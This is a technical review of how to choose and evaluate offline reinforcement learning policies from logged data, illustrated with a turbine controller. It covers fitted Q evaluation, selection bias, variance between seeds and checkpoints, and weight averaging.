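Tang and Wiens used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death. The 96 candidate policies differed in network size, learning rate and number of training rounds (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32), so the experiment included early stopping.

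| Score computed from the log | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Returns in a learned model of the patient | 0.66 |
| Hybrid of importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation | 0.64 |
| One-step error, or the training algorithm's own value estimates | below 0.3 |

Weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight of the episodes, which makes the estimates more stable but adds some bias. It also takes little compute, so Tang and Wiens tried using it to shortlist policies for fitted Q evaluation. With a shortlist of 24, this gave lower regret than fitted Q evaluation on all 96 candidates.

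The conditions in this experiment were favourable. The validation log held 10,000 episodes of entirely random treatment, so it covered the possible actions well. Tang and Wiens point out that real clinicians do not choose treatments at random, and regret rose slightly when they used a log from a nearly optimal policy that explored less. Some of the candidates were also probably easy to reject, because after one training round a policy takes only the next reward into account, and this simulator gives a reward only at the end.

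Zhang and Jiang tested their automatic version of the value-function tournament on five Atari video games. With 50,000 logged steps, it chose policies about as well as fitted Q evaluation did with a million. The comparison is rough because they had no offline way to tune fitted Q evaluation. They used the network design that had produced the best policy in one of the games, which they could know only by playing that game.

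On simulated robots with continuous actions, neither the tournament nor any other method without its own settings consistently beat a random ranking, because the value functions from training were too inaccurate. When Zhang and Jiang replaced them with functions from fitted Q evaluation, the tournament worked well, but so did ranking the policies by their fitted Q estimates. The tournament was more useful for tuning fitted Q evaluation, where it matched or beat the best single setting.

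Fu and colleagues built their benchmark to test evaluation methods under good and poor coverage. In one half, the logs come from agents that were still learning and so tried many actions, and the candidates are policies trained offline on those logs. In the other half, the logs come from sources such as human operators or random exploration, and most candidates were trained separately online, so they may behave quite differently from anything in the log. According to Tang and Wiens, fitted Q evaluation consistently ranked policies best in this benchmark too, while the performance of the other methods depended more on the task.

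### When one split of the data decides the winner

Most of these studies used large logs. When the log is small, how the engineers split it into training and validation episodes can determine which policy they choose. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) proved in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* that, for some tasks and logs, a single split leads to the wrong choice with substantial probability, and that the resulting loss can be comparable to the largest possible return. If the engineers instead average the validation scores over random splits, the probability of choosing correctly approaches 1 as the number of splits grows.

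The proof uses a chain of states in which random actions rarely reach the high reward. A turbine log could have the same problem. Suppose only three episodes show an efficient way to run at full load, and the engineers divide the log in half at random. The chance that all three land in the same half is one in four. No algorithm can learn from them if that is the validation half, and if it is the training half, an algorithm may learn the efficient method but the engineers can't use the validation data to check that it works. With an 80/20 split, the chance that all three land on the same side rises to 52%. With five independent half-and-half splits, the chance that every split fails in this way is about one in a thousand.

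Nie and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. Split the log at random into two halves.
2. Train a policy with each combination of algorithm and settings on one half, and estimate its value on the other.
3. Repeat this for several random splits, and average the estimates for each combination.
4. Take the combination with the highest average and train it once more on the whole log.

They tested it on eight datasets, four of which appear below with the true returns of the final policies. Five-fold cross-validation, the standard method in supervised learning, divides the log into five parts and validates on each part in turn.

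| Dataset | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 200 patients | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis with incomplete observations, 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Simulated robot manipulation (Transport) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Simulated one-legged robot, mixed-quality data | 2,530 | 3,481 | 3,658 | 3,658 |

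Nie and colleagues attribute the weak results of five-fold cross-validation on the 1,000-patient task to validation sets that each contain only a fifth of the episodes. Random splits can overlap, so each one can use half the episodes for validation, no matter how many splits there are.

On the same task, they also repeated the selection 500 times with 540 combinations of algorithm and settings. With a single split, the choices were spread fairly evenly over the candidates, many of which performed poorly. With five splits, the procedure picked good candidates much more often. The advantage of five splits shrank but did not disappear as the log grew to 5,000 patients. With 200 patients, even the policy chosen from five splits was still far from optimal.

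The procedure selects an algorithm and its settings, then trains a final policy that nobody has evaluated. Retraining helps on average because the policy learns from twice as much data. But if the results of the selected algorithm and settings depend strongly on the seed, the final policy can still turn out badly, and no held-out episodes are left to test it on. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not accurately estimate the final policy's value.

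### Failures

Even in simulation, the policy with the lowest held-out prediction error can be far from the best. Mandlekar and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, reported a case in which the policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7% of attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 80.7%. According to Nie and colleagues, the settings selected in that study by a reinforcement learning objective on a held-out fifth of the data did not perform well either. Yet on two of the study's datasets, the five-split procedure with fitted Q evaluation came within 0.04 of the optimal policy's score. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information to choose a good policy, at least among the candidates that Nie and colleagues considered.

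Fitted Q evaluation has also failed. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues trained 90 policies for Atari games with Conservative Q-learning, varying the number of training steps and the strength of the penalty that keeps value estimates low. They then ran fitted Q evaluation on five logs, none of which had been designed to be difficult. Kendall's rank correlation between the estimates and the true returns was 0.12 in Seaquest and 0.02 in Breakout.

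In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues compared fitted Q evaluation with random choice and with Identifiable BE Selection, their own method based on Bellman error. They used half of a million-step log for training and the other half for selection. For each game they made one candidate set from the first 500,000 training steps and another from the next 500,000. The normalised regret of random choice ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, leaving much room for improvement, but neither method consistently did better. The results of fitted Q evaluation varied greatly with the data it used. On the early Breakout candidates, the Bellman error method tended to choose policies with little training, because their value functions still predicted small numbers and so had small errors.

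The same methods worked much better on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, including versions with random disturbances. On these tasks, Liu and colleagues could make sure that the log covered all the candidates. Each method still had its own failures. In one case, fitted Q evaluation led to a bad choice because it greatly overestimated a single policy. Liu and colleagues therefore used fitted Q evaluation to choose ten candidates, then picked the one with the smallest estimated Bellman error. This combination performed consistently well on the small tasks, but on Atari it did not reliably beat random choice either.

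Choosing a good shortlist is easier than choosing the single best policy. In the sepsis simulator, every evaluation method that Tang and Wiens compared had nearly zero regret when regret was measured for the best of its top five policies. Engineers who can run a few trials may therefore need the log only to choose a shortlist. The bus study suggests running the shortlisted policies on different days and keeping the best. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a small amount of real interaction between comparing the policies and training them further. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing settings for a controller that will keep learning after deployment. It builds a model of the plant from the log and runs the whole learning process inside the model for each group of settings. None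 of these approaches lets the turbine engineers choose a fixed policy without any trial.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How the candidates differed | Rank correlation of fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Paine and colleagues | Algorithm, network size, learning rate, training length | Above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that copy logged actions |
| Tang and Wiens | Network size, learning rate, training length | 0.89 |
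| Liu and colleagues, Atari | Training length, strength of the penalty | 0.12 and 0.02 (Kendall) |

Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data, but this explains little of the gap. With normally distributed values, a Spearman correlation of 0.89 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.7.

Coverage is probably part of the explanation. The high correlations came from a log of random treatments and from policies that stayed close to the logged actions. Paine and colleagues used the same tasks and logs for all three algorithms, and the ranking was least reliable for the algorithm that was not constrained to stay close to the logged actions. Liu and colleagues attribute their Atari results to poor coverage, because those logs were not collected with the candidate policies in mind. In theory, too, fitted Q evaluation needs a log that covers every candidate.

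The amount of data may also matter. Zhang and Jiang write that fitted Q evaluation typically needs a million steps on Atari, and they found it did much worse with fewer. Liu and colleagues had half a million steps for selection. Both studies included Seaquest, so the game itself can't be the whole explanation.

Implementation details can also change the result. Zhang and Jiang found that their tournament almost always beat the simple one-step error by a wide margin, including on the pole-balancing task. Liu and colleagues ran a modified version of the same code on their own pole-balancing data and found that the two performed about equally. They suspect that the tournament divided the values too finely.

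The candidates' true values also affect the correlation. If estimation errors are independent of the true values, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between estimates and true values is

σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_error²)

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and σ_error is that of the errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Standard deviation of true values | Correlation |
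|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 |

The evaluation method is equally accurate in all three rows. A study that includes many badly trained policies can therefore report a high correlation, while a study of policies similar to one another reports a low one. This may partly explain why the sepsis and Atari results differ, since Liu and colleagues varied only two settings of one algorithm. However, neither study isolated the effect.

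Low correlation does little harm if the candidates are almost equal, but normalised regret doesn't show whether they are. A normalised regret of 0.5 means losing 1 point if the candidates' scores span 2 points, and 50 points if they span 100.

### Policies that differ only in seed

The turbine engineers might already have good settings and want to choose between several seeds. None of these ranking studies reports how well a method chooses among policies that differ only in seed. Fu and colleagues come closest, because some of their candidate sets include three seeds for each group of settings. But these sets also mix four algorithms, many settings and several checkpoints, and the benchmark scores a method on each set as a whole. A method could therefore score well by rejecting poor settings, even if it could not distinguish between seeds.

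In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets each. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the top quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about the same size. The engineers can therefore expect a selection method to remove bad settings more easily than it ranks the good ones, because the good ones score closer together and the same estimation errors do more damage to their ranking.

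Policies that differ only in seed could also be easier to compare than this suggests. They may depart from the logged actions in similar ways, so fitted Q evaluation may overestimate them all by a similar amount, and a shared error does not change their ranking. Researchers could test this by training, say, 50 such policies, ranking them from the log, and comparing the ranking with their true returns.

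*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a study of mechanical ventilation in intensive care, made a similar choice using real patient records. The researchers trained 500 models on different random selections of 80% of the data, evaluated each on the remaining 20% with weighted importance sampling, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. The models came from one method and differed because of the random split and the resulting grouping of patient states. Without a simulator, the researchers could not check whether the chosen model was truly better than the other 499.

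### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of many estimates creates a selection bias, even if each estimate is correct on average. Suppose ten policies all have a true return of 100, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen policy's estimated return will average about 115, although the policy is no better than the others. With 100 equal policies, the chosen policy's estimate is about 25 points too high on average, and with 5,000 it is about 37 points too high.

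Choosing among the policies does no harm in this example, because they are equal, but the engineers would overestimate the chosen policy's return. If the old controller's return is 110, they would replace it with a policy that is 10 points worse.

Now suppose the true returns vary, with a standard deviation of 5 around an average of 100, while the errors stay the same. On average, the policy with the highest estimate among ten has an estimated return of about 117 and a true return of about 103, while the best policy in the set has a true return of about 108. Choosing from the log still beats choosing at random, but it achieves less than half of the possible improvement, and the estimate overstates the chosen policy's true return by about 14 points.

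The bias is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose ten policies are equally good, nine of them stay close to the log and have errors with a standard deviation of 5, and the tenth departs from it and has errors with a standard deviation of 30. The tenth policy gets the highest estimate about 40% of the time, whereas a random choice would pick it 10% of the time. When it ranks first, it looks almost 30 points better than it is. Fitted Q evaluation is least reliable for policies that depart from the log, so picking the highest estimate favours the policies the engineers know least about. The ventilation researchers' use of a lower confidence bound is one defence because it penalises uncertain estimates, but it does not remove the bias. Among 500 equally good models with independent errors of the same size, the highest estimate would still be about three standard deviations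 too high. A model could also rank first because the patients in its own 20% happened to have better outcomes.

Averaging over several splits reduces the noise. If the errors on five splits were independent, the 15-point bias among ten equal policies would fall to about 7. The actual reduction is smaller because the splits reuse the same episodes.

The engineers can also set aside a third part of the log and use it only to re-estimate the winning policy's value. This removes the selection bias, because the luck that made the policy win does not carry over to the held-out episodes. But it leaves less data for training and selection, and it can't correct errors from poor coverage, because the old controller generated these episodes too.

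## How much trained policies differ between seeds and stopping points

A poor choice of policy matters little if the candidates perform almost equally well. Researchers have used simulators to measure how much performance can differ between policies trained with the same algorithm, settings and dataset. Some found differences of less than one point on a 100-point scale, while others found that some runs succeeded and others failed completely. The measured spread depends on the task, the algorithm and how much the researchers averaged their results before calculating it.

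### Episodes, checkpoints and seeds

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of variation: in a single policy's score from one episode to the next, between policies from different checkpoints of a single run, and between runs with different seeds.

Suppose the turbine engineers have a simulator. They train with three seeds, save three late checkpoints from each run, and test each checkpoint for two episodes:

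| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Seed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 85, 95 | 80, 100 | 95, 85 | 90 |
| Seed 2 | 100, 80 | 50, 10 | 70, 50 | 60 |
| Seed 3 | 110, 100 | 95, 85 | 65, 85 | 90 |

The 18 scores have an average of 80 and a variance of 550, which splits exactly into three parts:

| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Mean squared distance of each score from its checkpoint's average | 100 |
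| Checkpoints | Mean squared distance of each checkpoint's average from its seed's average | 250 |
| Seeds | Mean squared distance of each seed's average from 80 | 200 |

A research paper would typically average each seed's scores first and report 80 ± 14, where 14 is the square root of 200. This hides the average of 30 at seed 2's second checkpoint and the episode that scored 10. A learning curve averaged over the seeds would run 95, 70, 75, and smoothing it over three checkpoints would turn it into a flat line at 80.

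More testing makes the reported spread smaller still. Suppose the three variances in the table are the true ones and the checkpoints vary independently. If the engineers average each seed over K checkpoints with E episodes each, the variance between seeds is

200 + 250/K + 100/(K × E)

With ten checkpoints and ten episodes, the variance of the averaged score is 226, a standard deviation of 15. But the engineers will deploy one checkpoint from one seed. The true value of such a policy has a variance of 200 between seeds plus 250 between checkpoints, which gives 450, a standard deviation of 21. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so averaging removes less of the variation than the formula suggests.

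### Fujimoto and Gu's measurements

In 2021, Fujimoto and Gu drew attention to this problem in offline learning. They used logs from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, in the public D4RL collection. They trained each algorithm for one million steps with five seeds. Every 5,000 steps, they ran the current policy for ten episodes, which gave 200 evaluations per run.

They looked first at the final evaluation and compared its worst episode with the policy's usual performance. For TD3, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, the gap was typically small. For every offline algorithm they tested, it was surprisingly large. A policy with a good average could therefore still do badly in some episodes. Random action choices were probably not the cause, because the effect also appeared with their own method, TD3+BC, which always takes the same action in the same state.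 (TD3+BC is TD3 with a behaviour cloning term that keeps the policy close to the log.)

They then looked at the worst of each run's last ten evaluations, which span the final 5% of training. The offline policies again showed large drops, but online TD3 did not. An engineer who stopped training a little earlier or later could have ended up with a much worse policy.

Some of the apparent variation between checkpoints may be variation between episodes. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 30 points, a ten-episode average has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. The worst of ten such averages will then fall about 15 points below the mean, even if the policy has stopped changing.

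The paper's main results average the last ten evaluations for each seed and give the standard deviation over seeds. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table includes Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and Fisher-BRC, another method that penalises departures from the logged behaviour:

| Robot and log | CQL | Fisher-BRC | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 37.2 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 0.5 | 42.8 ± 0.3 |
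| Hopper, medium | 44.2 ± 10.8 | 99.4 ± 0.4 | 99.5 ± 1.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.4 ± 1.2 | 90.6 ± 43.3 | 112.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 103.8 ± 7.6 | 79.9 ± 32.4 | 105.7 ± 2.7 |

A medium log comes from a partly trained policy, and a medium-expert log mixes that policy's data with an expert's. On the Hopper medium-expert log, Fisher-BRC averaged 90.6, with a standard deviation more than 200 times that of TD3+BC. Four seeds scoring 112 and one scoring 4 would produce almost exactly this average and standard deviation. If the seeds did score this way, Fisher-BRC usually matched TD3+BC, and none of its runs scored close to the average.

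Chan and colleagues advise against using the standard deviation because training results often form two clusters. They prefer the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. But this range is zero for four scores of 112 and one of 4. They therefore also measure risk with the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst fifth of these runs, that average is 4.

A small spread over five seeds is weak evidence of reliability. If one run in ten fails, five seeds will include no failure 59% of the time, and ten seeds will include none 35% of the time.

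### Repeat measurements and online training

Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) reran several offline algorithms with ten seeds each in *For SALE*. On the Hopper medium-expert log, TD3+BC scored 98.1 with a 95% confidence interval of ±10.7, and IQL, another widely used method, scored 64.2 ± 32.0. A confidence interval describes uncertainty in the average, so it is narrower than the spread of the runs. These intervals correspond to standard deviations of roughly 15 to 17 for TD3+BC and 45 to 52 for IQL.

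The later paper therefore did not reproduce the earlier figure of 0.2 for TD3+BC, but its experiment was not an exact repeat. TD3+BC's score on the Hopper medium log also fell, from 99.5 to 59.1, which suggests that the data or the simulator had changed. The later paper reports final performance, whereas the earlier one averaged ten evaluations per seed.

Fujimoto and colleagues also found that online training was less stable than the 2021 comparison had implied. They trained TD3 for five million steps and examined evaluations from the last million steps. After any given evaluation, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten would be at least 50% worse. If such drops were independent, the chance for each later evaluation would be about 3.5%.

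This conflicts with the 2021 finding that online TD3 had no large drops late in training. Both findings may be correct, because the later study trained for longer and the two studies used different measures (a count of severe drops and the worst of the last ten evaluations). But the later result shows that online training can also produce unstable policies.

It also shows how a standard learning curve hides the problem. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a typical curve with ten episodes per evaluation, ten seeds, and smoothing over ten evaluations, so each point averages 1,000 episodes from 100 different policies. They plotted single runs beside these curves, and the single runs fluctuated far more.

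For online training, Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to hold each policy fixed for up to 20 episodes and save it if its worst episode beats that of the previously saved policy. They have to turn this procedure off for offline training.

### A study with small seed variance

Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, found much smaller differences between seeds. They studied goal-conditioned offline learning, in which the policy receives a goal as an extra input, such as a position in a maze. They tested four algorithms on four tasks. For each algorithm and task they tried 64 combinations of two settings, with five seeds per combination. They calculated the variance of the final success rate over the seeds, then averaged it over the combinations and algorithms:

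| Task | Mean seed variance (success from 0 to 1) | Standard deviation in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Walking through a large maze | 0.0025 | 5.0 |
| Walking through a medium maze | 0.0038 | 6.2 |
| Moving a cube | 0.0043 | 6.6 |
| Arranging several objects | 0.0026 | 5.1 |

For individual algorithms, the mean variance ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0056, or about 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

Chance in the evaluations could account for much of this variance. Each evaluation used ten episodes, presumably for each of five goals. If so, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time would have a variance of 0.25/50 = 0.005 from chance alone, more than any value in the table. The true differences between these seeds may therefore be even smaller.

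However, the design left out a major source of variation. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases, and after the first, every run began each phase from the same checkpoint, taken from the best combination of settings so far. The five seeds in the final phase therefore shared the same initial weights and differed only in how the data was sampled and how goals were assigned to it. A run that had gone wrong early would have restarted from a good policy.

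Another experiment on the medium maze suggests that these restarts mattered. When two of the algorithms trained without interruption, the share of setting combinations that reached 25% success fell from 81% to 42% for one algorithm and from 91% to 66% for the other. This experiment compared settings and used only three seeds, so it doesn't show how much results would have varied between seeds without restarts.

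The average over 64 combinations can also hide a few unstable ones. If 60 combinations had no seed variance and four had a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean variance would be about 0.0039, close to the figure for the medium maze. Combinations that always fail have no variance, which lowers the average. For two of the algorithms, the more successful combinations were often more variable. Töpperwien and colleagues use the low averages to argue that seed noise does not explain their comparison of settings. The data support that argument better than they support a general claim that seeds hardly matter.

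### Separating seeds from test noise

Researchers can measure test noise by evaluating the same policy several times. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) did this for grid-world agents that were not trained offline. Test noise explained 16% of the variance between seeds for networks with a memory and 37% for networks without one, so most of the variance came from differences between the trained policies. Still, for 8 of the 30 runs with a memory, new test episodes changed whether the run was judged to have learned the task.

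More episodes reduce this noise. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the evaluation procedure for OGBench, the benchmark Töpperwien and colleagues took their tasks from. Researchers test each of the last three checkpoints for 50 episodes on each of five goals, or 750 episodes per seed. For a policy that succeeds half the time, this gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. But the procedure also averages over the checkpoints, so it cannot show how much the success rate depends on the stopping point.

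### Results across a large benchmark

*OGBench* (2024) compares six goal-conditioned algorithms on dozens of datasets, using eight seeds when the policy's input is the robot's state and four when it is only camera images. Most of the standard deviations across seeds are a few percentage points, but some are far larger.

The largest difference between seeds occurs in a puzzle that a robot arm must solve from camera images by pressing buttons on a 4 × 4 grid. HIQL, an algorithm that plans through intermediate goals, succeeded in 60 ± 41% of attempts. On the two larger versions of the puzzle, it succeeded in 13 ± 9% and 9 ± 6%. In all three results, the standard deviation is about two thirds of the average. One seed at zero and three equal seeds would give a ratio of exactly two thirds, so one run in four probably failed completely each time.

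Averaging over goals can hide further variation. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists results for each of the five goals in a maze where the policy steers a point. One method had these success rates:

| Goal | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94 ± 6 |
| 2 | 0 ± 0 |
| 3 | 100 ± 0 |
| 4 | 3 ± 5 |
| 5 | 44 ± 39 |
| Average of all five | 48 ± 10 |

The choice of seed would matter a great deal to an operator who needed goal 5, even though the seeds look fairly similar in the last row. Similarly, two turbine controllers could have equal average returns while one of them handled full load badly.

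Small differences between seeds are also common. *ACSAC* (2026) reports results for a new offline method with four seeds and again with eight. The method's success rate at moving two cubes was 85% both times. With eight seeds, the 95% confidence interval ran from 84% to 85%, which implies that the seeds differed by about one percentage point. Other narrow intervals in the same results are weaker evidence of reliability, because the success rate was 0% or 100% and left little room for variation.

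### Where large spreads occur

In these studies, each algorithm's reliability varied from one dataset to another. Fisher-BRC's standard deviation was 0.4 on one Hopper log and 43.3 on another, while CQL's was 10.8 on the first and 1.2 on the second. The turbine engineers therefore can't assume that an algorithm with a small spread on someone else's data will have a small spread on their own.

The task has a clearer influence. In both sets of D4RL results, the largest spreads were on Hopper or Walker2d, while HalfCheetah's were usually small. Hopper and Walker2d can fall over, which ends the episode, so one mistake can lose most of the return. HalfCheetah's episodes continue whatever position it is in. In OGBench, several of the largest spreads were on tasks with camera images, but those results also come from only four seeds.

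The data's effect on the spread between seeds is less consistent. In the 2023 results, IQL and CQL varied much more on the mixed medium-expert log for Hopper than on the medium log. On the 4 × 4 puzzle with camera images, a noisier log that covered more states improved HIQL's result and reduced the spread, from 60 ± 41% to 84 ± 4%. On a smaller puzzle without camera images, the noisier log improved another algorithm's result but increased the spread, from 6 ± 1% to 42 ± 19%. Better data can increase the spread by letting some seeds succeed where all had failed before.

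### What the simulator leaves out

All of these figures describe repeated training on one log. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), for example, a new seed changes the randomness of training and testing but not the dataset. If the turbine company had logged a different month, it would have obtained different policies, and it can't measure that difference by training with more seeds on the existing log. For small logs, which data were logged may matter more than the seed, since Nie and colleagues found that even splitting the same log differently could change which policy they selected.

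The published spreads also usually come from runs with settings that researchers had already tuned in the simulator. An engineer who must guess the settings may see more failures, or get policies that are all poor and so differ very little.

Differences between seeds are harder to detect on real equipment than in a simulator, because equipment wears out and conditions change between tests. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, found that even the same checkpoint scored differently when tested again, so it tested whether seeds differed by more than this noise.

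The engineers could at least check from the log whether different seeds learned similar value functions, but they may learn little about returns from such agreement. Töpperwien and colleagues compared how seeds ranked actions by their estimated advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. On the medium maze, the rank correlation between seeds ranged from 0.75 for one algorithm to 0.95 for another. Yet the variance of the success rate was nearly the same for all four algorithms, between 0.0035 and 0.0041.

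## Why small changes in weights can change returns so much

A policy's actions affect which states it sees next, so a tiny change in its weights can grow into a large change in return. Researchers traced the swings in return between neighbouring checkpoints to this effect by training policies under very easy conditions and changing one thing at a time. Their clearest results come from behaviour cloning, and some may not carry over to methods that learn a value function.

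### Swings from one update to the next

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to copy expert controllers for simulated robots, mainly the two-legged Walker2d. To remove the usual causes of failure, they used 1,000 expert episodes of 1,000 steps each (900 for training and 100 for validation), a deterministic simulator and expert, and a copying network larger than the expert's. Every test used the same 20 starting positions, so two policies could score differently only because their weights differed.

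Held-out loss fell smoothly during training while returns swung up and down. Block and colleagues tested the policy after each of 10,000 consecutive updates. Returns varied by more than half of the maximum, with large jumps even from one update to the next, while the loss moved by less than 1% of its range. They also moved the weights of single checkpoints by small amounts in the directions of two random training steps and tested the resulting policies. Good and bad policies had very similar weights, although the loss changed almost linearly over the same area. An engineer therefore could not have used held-out loss to decide which of two neighbouring policies to keep.

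### How a small difference grows

The explanation that Block and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Each update uses a small random batch of the data, by default 32 rows, so its direction is partly random. This is update noise.
2. The policy's weights end up slightly different from what another batch would have produced.
3. In any given state, the policy therefore chooses a slightly different action.
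4. That action leads to a slightly different state, to which the policy responds with another slightly different action. If the plant and the policy together enlarge deviations, the difference grows at every step.

A difference that grows by 5% per step is about 131 times as large after 100 steps, since 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131.

For example, suppose x is the deviation of the turbine's speed from its set point, in per cent. Left alone, the deviation grows by 10% per step. The controller applies a correction of −kx, so the next deviation is (1.1 − k)x. The old controller used k = 0.12, the log contains no deviation above 0.01, and the turbine shuts down if the deviation reaches 1. An episode starts at 0.01:

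| k | Growth factor per step | Largest action error on the log | Deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (old controller) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0013 |
| 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.0003 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.0007 | 1.3, after a shutdown at step 95 |

(The last deviation ignores the shutdown.) Both copies fit the held-out rows almost perfectly. The copy with k = 0.09 completes 100 steps without a shutdown but would shut the turbine down at step 463 of a longer episode. If update noise repeatedly moves k across 0.1, the return of a long episode jumps between excellent and terrible while the loss barely changes.

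Block and colleagues proved that such a gap can be exponential. They constructed a deterministic task of H steps in which the copy's error is at most δ times the size of the deviation. Leaving out constants, the cloning loss is at most Hδ², but the loss of return can reach

H(e^(Hδ) − 1)

With H = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the first expression is 0.1 and the second is about 22 million.

Walking robots also have cliffs, since a slightly late step can cause a fall. Block and colleagues tested the effect of a cliff with two small linear systems. The first did not amplify deviations much, and its returns barely oscillated. The second behaved like a spring near an edge, and the episode ended if the state crossed the edge. Its returns swung sharply, even though the policy was only a linear function.

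How serious the problem is therefore depends on the system being controlled. Among the simulated robots, the swings were much smaller on Humanoid and the four-legged Ant than on Walker2d. The effect might be small in a turbine that settles back to its set point by itself and large in one that runs close to a safety limit.

### What failed to help

Block and colleagues tried 278 variations in total. They measured oscillation as the gap between the best and worst average return among the checkpoints from the middle half of training. In the table, a gap of 1 equals the expert's average return, and each figure is the median of three seeds on Walker2d. The feed-forward network takes only the current state and the previous action as input, while the transformer takes the last 32 states and actions.

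| Change to the training procedure | Feed-forward network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited fresh expert data | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Dropout (switching off 10% of units at random) | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Three times the usual weight decay | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Batches 16 times as large | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Much faster learning-rate decay | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Averaged weights | 0.03 | 0.10 |

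A shortage of data cannot be the sole cause, because the networks in the second row trained on new expert episodes at every step and still oscillated. Dropout and weight decay, two standard defences against overfitting, did not help, although reducing the transformer's weight decay to a tenth of the usual amount cut the gap from 0.56 to 0.17. Changing the size of the network did not remove the swings, but shallower networks often had smaller ones.

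Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. A second set of feed-forward runs, apparently with the same default settings, had a gap of 0.31 instead of 0.19. Doubling the batch size gave 0.44, worse than the default, although a batch 16 times as large gave 0.13. Three seeds are too few to rank interventions with similar results, but the effect of averaging the weights is far larger than this noise.

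More expert data did not reduce the swings, but data that includes recoveries from mistakes might. In a small informal test, Block and colleagues disturbed the expert while it was collecting data so that the episodes included such recoveries, and this appeared to reduce the swings significantly. Adding noise to the logged states afterwards did not, presumably because the log still contained no real recoveries. The turbine engineers can't go back and disturb the old controller, but a log that already contains disturbances and corrections may be more useful to them than a longer log of smooth running.

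### Averaging the weights

The most effective remedy was an exponential moving average of the weights. Training proceeds as usual, and after each update the program also adjusts a second copy of the network:

θ̄ₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)θ̄ₜ + αθₜ₊₁

Here θ is the list of weights from training, θ̄ is the averaged list, and α is a small number. With α = 0.0001, the average mostly reflects the last 10,000 or so updates. The engineers would deploy the averaged copy. They need no returns to compute it, so the method works offline. Its main drawback is that it needs memory for one more copy of the network.

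A policy with a single weight shows why averaging helps so much when a small change in weights can make a policy fail. Suppose the ideal weight is 0 and the policy fails if the weight is more than 0.3 away from it. Each update moves the weight by a tenth of its estimated distance from the ideal, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Procedure | Standard deviation of the weight | Share of time beyond the cliff |
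|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Learning rate 0.1, averaged with α = 0.01 | 0.07 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 0.07 | about 1 in 40,000 |

The last row shows that a lower learning rate can have nearly the same effect. Using it from the start makes learning about ten times slower, so the engineers would normally reduce the rate only later. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) describes a similar equivalence in supervised learning, where averaging can act as a proxy for a shorter learning-rate schedule.

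In experiments by Block and colleagues, averaging narrowed the gap for all 24 combinations of network type and size. It helped only slightly for two of the smallest networks (in one, the gap fell from 0.64 to 0.60), probably because they had not learned the task well. On the one-legged Hopper, the gap fell from 0.37 to 0.12. On HalfCheetah, where cloning never fully succeeded, it fell only from 0.29 to 0.25, and the final return was slightly lower with averaging (0.54) than without it (0.60).

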